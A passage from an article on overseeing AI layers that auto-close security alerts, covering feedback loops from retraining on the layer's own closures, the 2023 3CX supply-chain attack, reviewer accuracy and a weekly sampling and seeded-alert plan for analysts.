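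Retraining the layer on its own closures can turn occasional mistakes into consistent ones. Suppose ten alerts in a month come from the same kind of attack. The layer closes six, and analysts correctly identify the other four. If the team labels the six closures harmless, 60% of the next model's training examples of this attack will be mislabeled. That model may close eight of the next ten, leaving only two correct examples for the model after it.

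The team would see fewer and fewer confirmed attacks of this kind, which could look like an improvement. Seeded alerts can reveal the problem, because the layer will start closing those too. The team can fix it by training only on alerts that people judged without seeing the layer's verdict, including the 1% held back from closure. The same restriction applies when an agent receives past decisions as guidance, as it does at Elastic.

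### The correct alerts about 3CX

People can also overrule automation that is right. In March 2023, attackers put malicious code into the desktop phone app of 3CX, which had more than 600,000 customers. Security companies linked the attackers to North Korea. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that SentinelOne's security software detected a jump in suspicious behaviour from the app on 22 March and automatically blocked it for about a week.

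Customers discussed the alerts on 3CX's forum, decided that SentinelOne had made a mistake, and created exceptions so that the app could run (Goodin, 2023, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*). On 28 March, a 3CX support representative advised them to contact SentinelOne. When one customer suggested that 3CX do so itself, the representative replied that it wasn't really the company's place to comment. The security company CrowdStrike reported the attack the next day.

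3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told CyberScoop that security products often flagged the company's app, so "we didn't take it that seriously" (*‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*). The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it. A second check a few days later gave the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

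This was much like an agent treating an empty search as evidence that an alert is harmless. SentinelOne had reacted to the app's behaviour when it ran, which a clean file scan didn't explain. The number of customers with the same alert was also weak evidence of a false alarm, because either a faulty detector or a compromised update could trigger alerts for many customers. A triage agent that relied on file scans and the app's valid signature might well have made the same mistake as the people.

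Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company's AI blocked the 3CX update and that its researchers needed almost a day to work out why, which is longer than ordinary triage allows. The vendor is praising its own product, but the delay is believable. An analyst who has only five minutes for such an alert should be able to leave it open.

MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* notes that only some systems were affected, so the consequences could have been worse. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where its staff follow up customers' alerts with the company whose software raised them.

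### What reviewers miss

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, lowers a reviewer's accuracy, d. It did so for the analysts in Bono's trial who saw the agent's verdict first.

People also tend to miss a larger share of what they're searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If one in 1,000 closed alerts is real, a team that reviews 60 a week will see a real one about every 17 weeks, and by then may have stopped expecting any.

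Seeded alerts also help estimate d, because those that the layer escalates test the analysts. If analysts recognise 104 of 130 escalated seeds, d is about 0.8. This estimate may be too high for the normal queue if the seeds are obvious or so frequent that analysts start looking for them.

Accuracy can also fall during a shift. Ndichu and colleagues define decision quality degradation as accuracy at the start of the shift minus accuracy at a later time. A team can estimate it by placing seeds in the first and last hours and comparing results over several months.

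Skill is harder to preserve because junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by handling routine alerts, and the layer removes most of those. Each analyst could spend half a day a month on an unfiltered queue, which would also be practice for an outage. If analysts worked more slowly and missed more seeded alerts in these sessions, that would suggest the team is losing skill.

### A model in which full review lowers detection

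*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) reports a simulation of how much AI-flagged activity people should review. The system raises an alert if any of its three detectors flags an event. Together, the detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review some of these alerts, and the software automatically acts on the rest as if they were real attacks.

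The simulation assumes a reviewer accuracy of 0.90, so an analyst recognises 90% of the attacks and dismisses the other 10%. The analyst also wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless alerts. The results compare reviewing 12% of alerts with reviewing all of them:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

With full review, the detection rate is 0.9836 × 0.90, or 0.885, because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the flagged attacks. Attacks make up 2% of events in the simulation, so for every 10,000 events, full review would miss about 17 more attacks but avoid about 1,170 needless actions. Ignoring the time analysts spend reading, full review is worthwhile if missing an attack is less than about 68 times as bad as taking a needless action.

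This result depends on the software acting on every unread alert, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't apply to a layer that closes those alerts. If the software in this simulation closed them, reviewing 12% of alerts would catch only about 10.6% of attacks (0.9836 × 0.12 × 0.90), and reviewing every alert would catch 88.5%.

Their formulas don't support their conclusion that the best share of alerts to review lies somewhere between none and all. As review increases, detection and false alarms both fall in a straight line. If every miss, needless action and review has a fixed cost, the total cost also changes in a straight line, so it is lowest when analysts review either no alerts or all of them. A middle value could be best if accuracy fell as analysts got busier, or if they read the most doubtful alerts first, but the simulation includes neither effect.

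The model's reviewer accuracy and detector settings are assumptions, and nobody has tested it against a real SOC. The model is useful for showing that a second opinion can remove correct alerts as well as false ones, as happened with 3CX.

### A weekly plan for a team of four

Take the team from the halt example, with 1,000 alerts a day and 900 closures. That makes 6,300 closures a week, and suppose 200 of them involve important accounts or machines. The 700 escalated alerts take about 58 of the team's 160 weekly hours. Another ten hours would cover the following checks:

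| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare alert counts for every source and route | 6 minutes on each of 5 days | 0.5 |
| Read closures with the verdict hidden | 60 at 5 minutes | 5 |
| Have a second analyst reread some of them | 6 at 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| Insert seeded alerts and check the results | 10 at 9 minutes | 1.5 |
| Search for closed alerts linked to recent incidents | 1 incident | 0.5 |
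| Renew or delete expiring rules | 4 at 15 minutes | 1 |
| Decide which classes to halt or extend | 2 people for 30 minutes | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

The 60 closures are the unmarked 1% from the switch-on plan. Software randomly picks 20 from the 200 important closures and 40 from the other 6,100.

A weekly sample of 40 ordinary closures will usually reveal a serious fault quickly. If 5% of ordinary closures after an update were real alerts, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one in the first week. If 1% were real, the chance would be 33% in one week and 80% over four weeks.

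Reading a sample of closures can't rule out rare misses. After 13 weeks without finding a miss, the team would have read 520 of 79,300 ordinary closures, and by the rule of three, about 460 of the 79,300 could still be real alerts. The seeds give stronger evidence about the attacks they represent. If the layer escalates all 130 seeds in those 13 weeks, the upper bound on its miss rate for similar attacks is 2.3%.

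The team should agree on its responses before it sees any results:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One of the 20 important closures was real | Halt that class the same day and read the other 180 important closures from that week, which takes 15 hours |
| One of the 40 ordinary closures was real | Read 40 more from the same class and halt it if another is real |
| The layer closed a seeded alert | Halt that class until someone finds the cause |
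| The alert counts don't match | Repair the route and send the lost alerts to people |
| Two classes had misses in the same week | Halt all automatic closure and look for a shared cause |
| The team read fewer than 30 closures in each of two weeks | Halt the newest class until the reviews are up to date |
| A class has reached its target of clean reviews | Reduce its sample to five a week, and start the count again after any change to the detector, rule or model |

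The rule about unread samples matters most in a busy month, when a team is tempted to skip the reviews but let the layer keep closing alerts. Large review targets also need planning. The 750 clean reviews in the earlier policy for antivirus upgrades would take 19 weeks at 40 a week, even if every sampled alert came from that class. Most of those reviews therefore belong in shadow mode, before the layer closes anything.

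A heart clinic could do something similar in an hour a week if the device maker gives it access to the hidden recordings. In Scotland, AccuRhythm hid 120 pause alerts and 887 atrial fibrillation alerts in up to a year. With patients who faint, the clinic should read every hidden pause. At two or three a week and 11.3 minutes each, that would take about 26 minutes. The clinic could use the rest of the hour to read three randomly chosen atrial fibrillation alerts. If none of the alerts sampled this way over a year proved true, the upper bound would be about 17 true alerts among the 887. A single true pause among the hidden alerts should be enough for the clinic to stop filtering pauses until the maker can explain the mistake.
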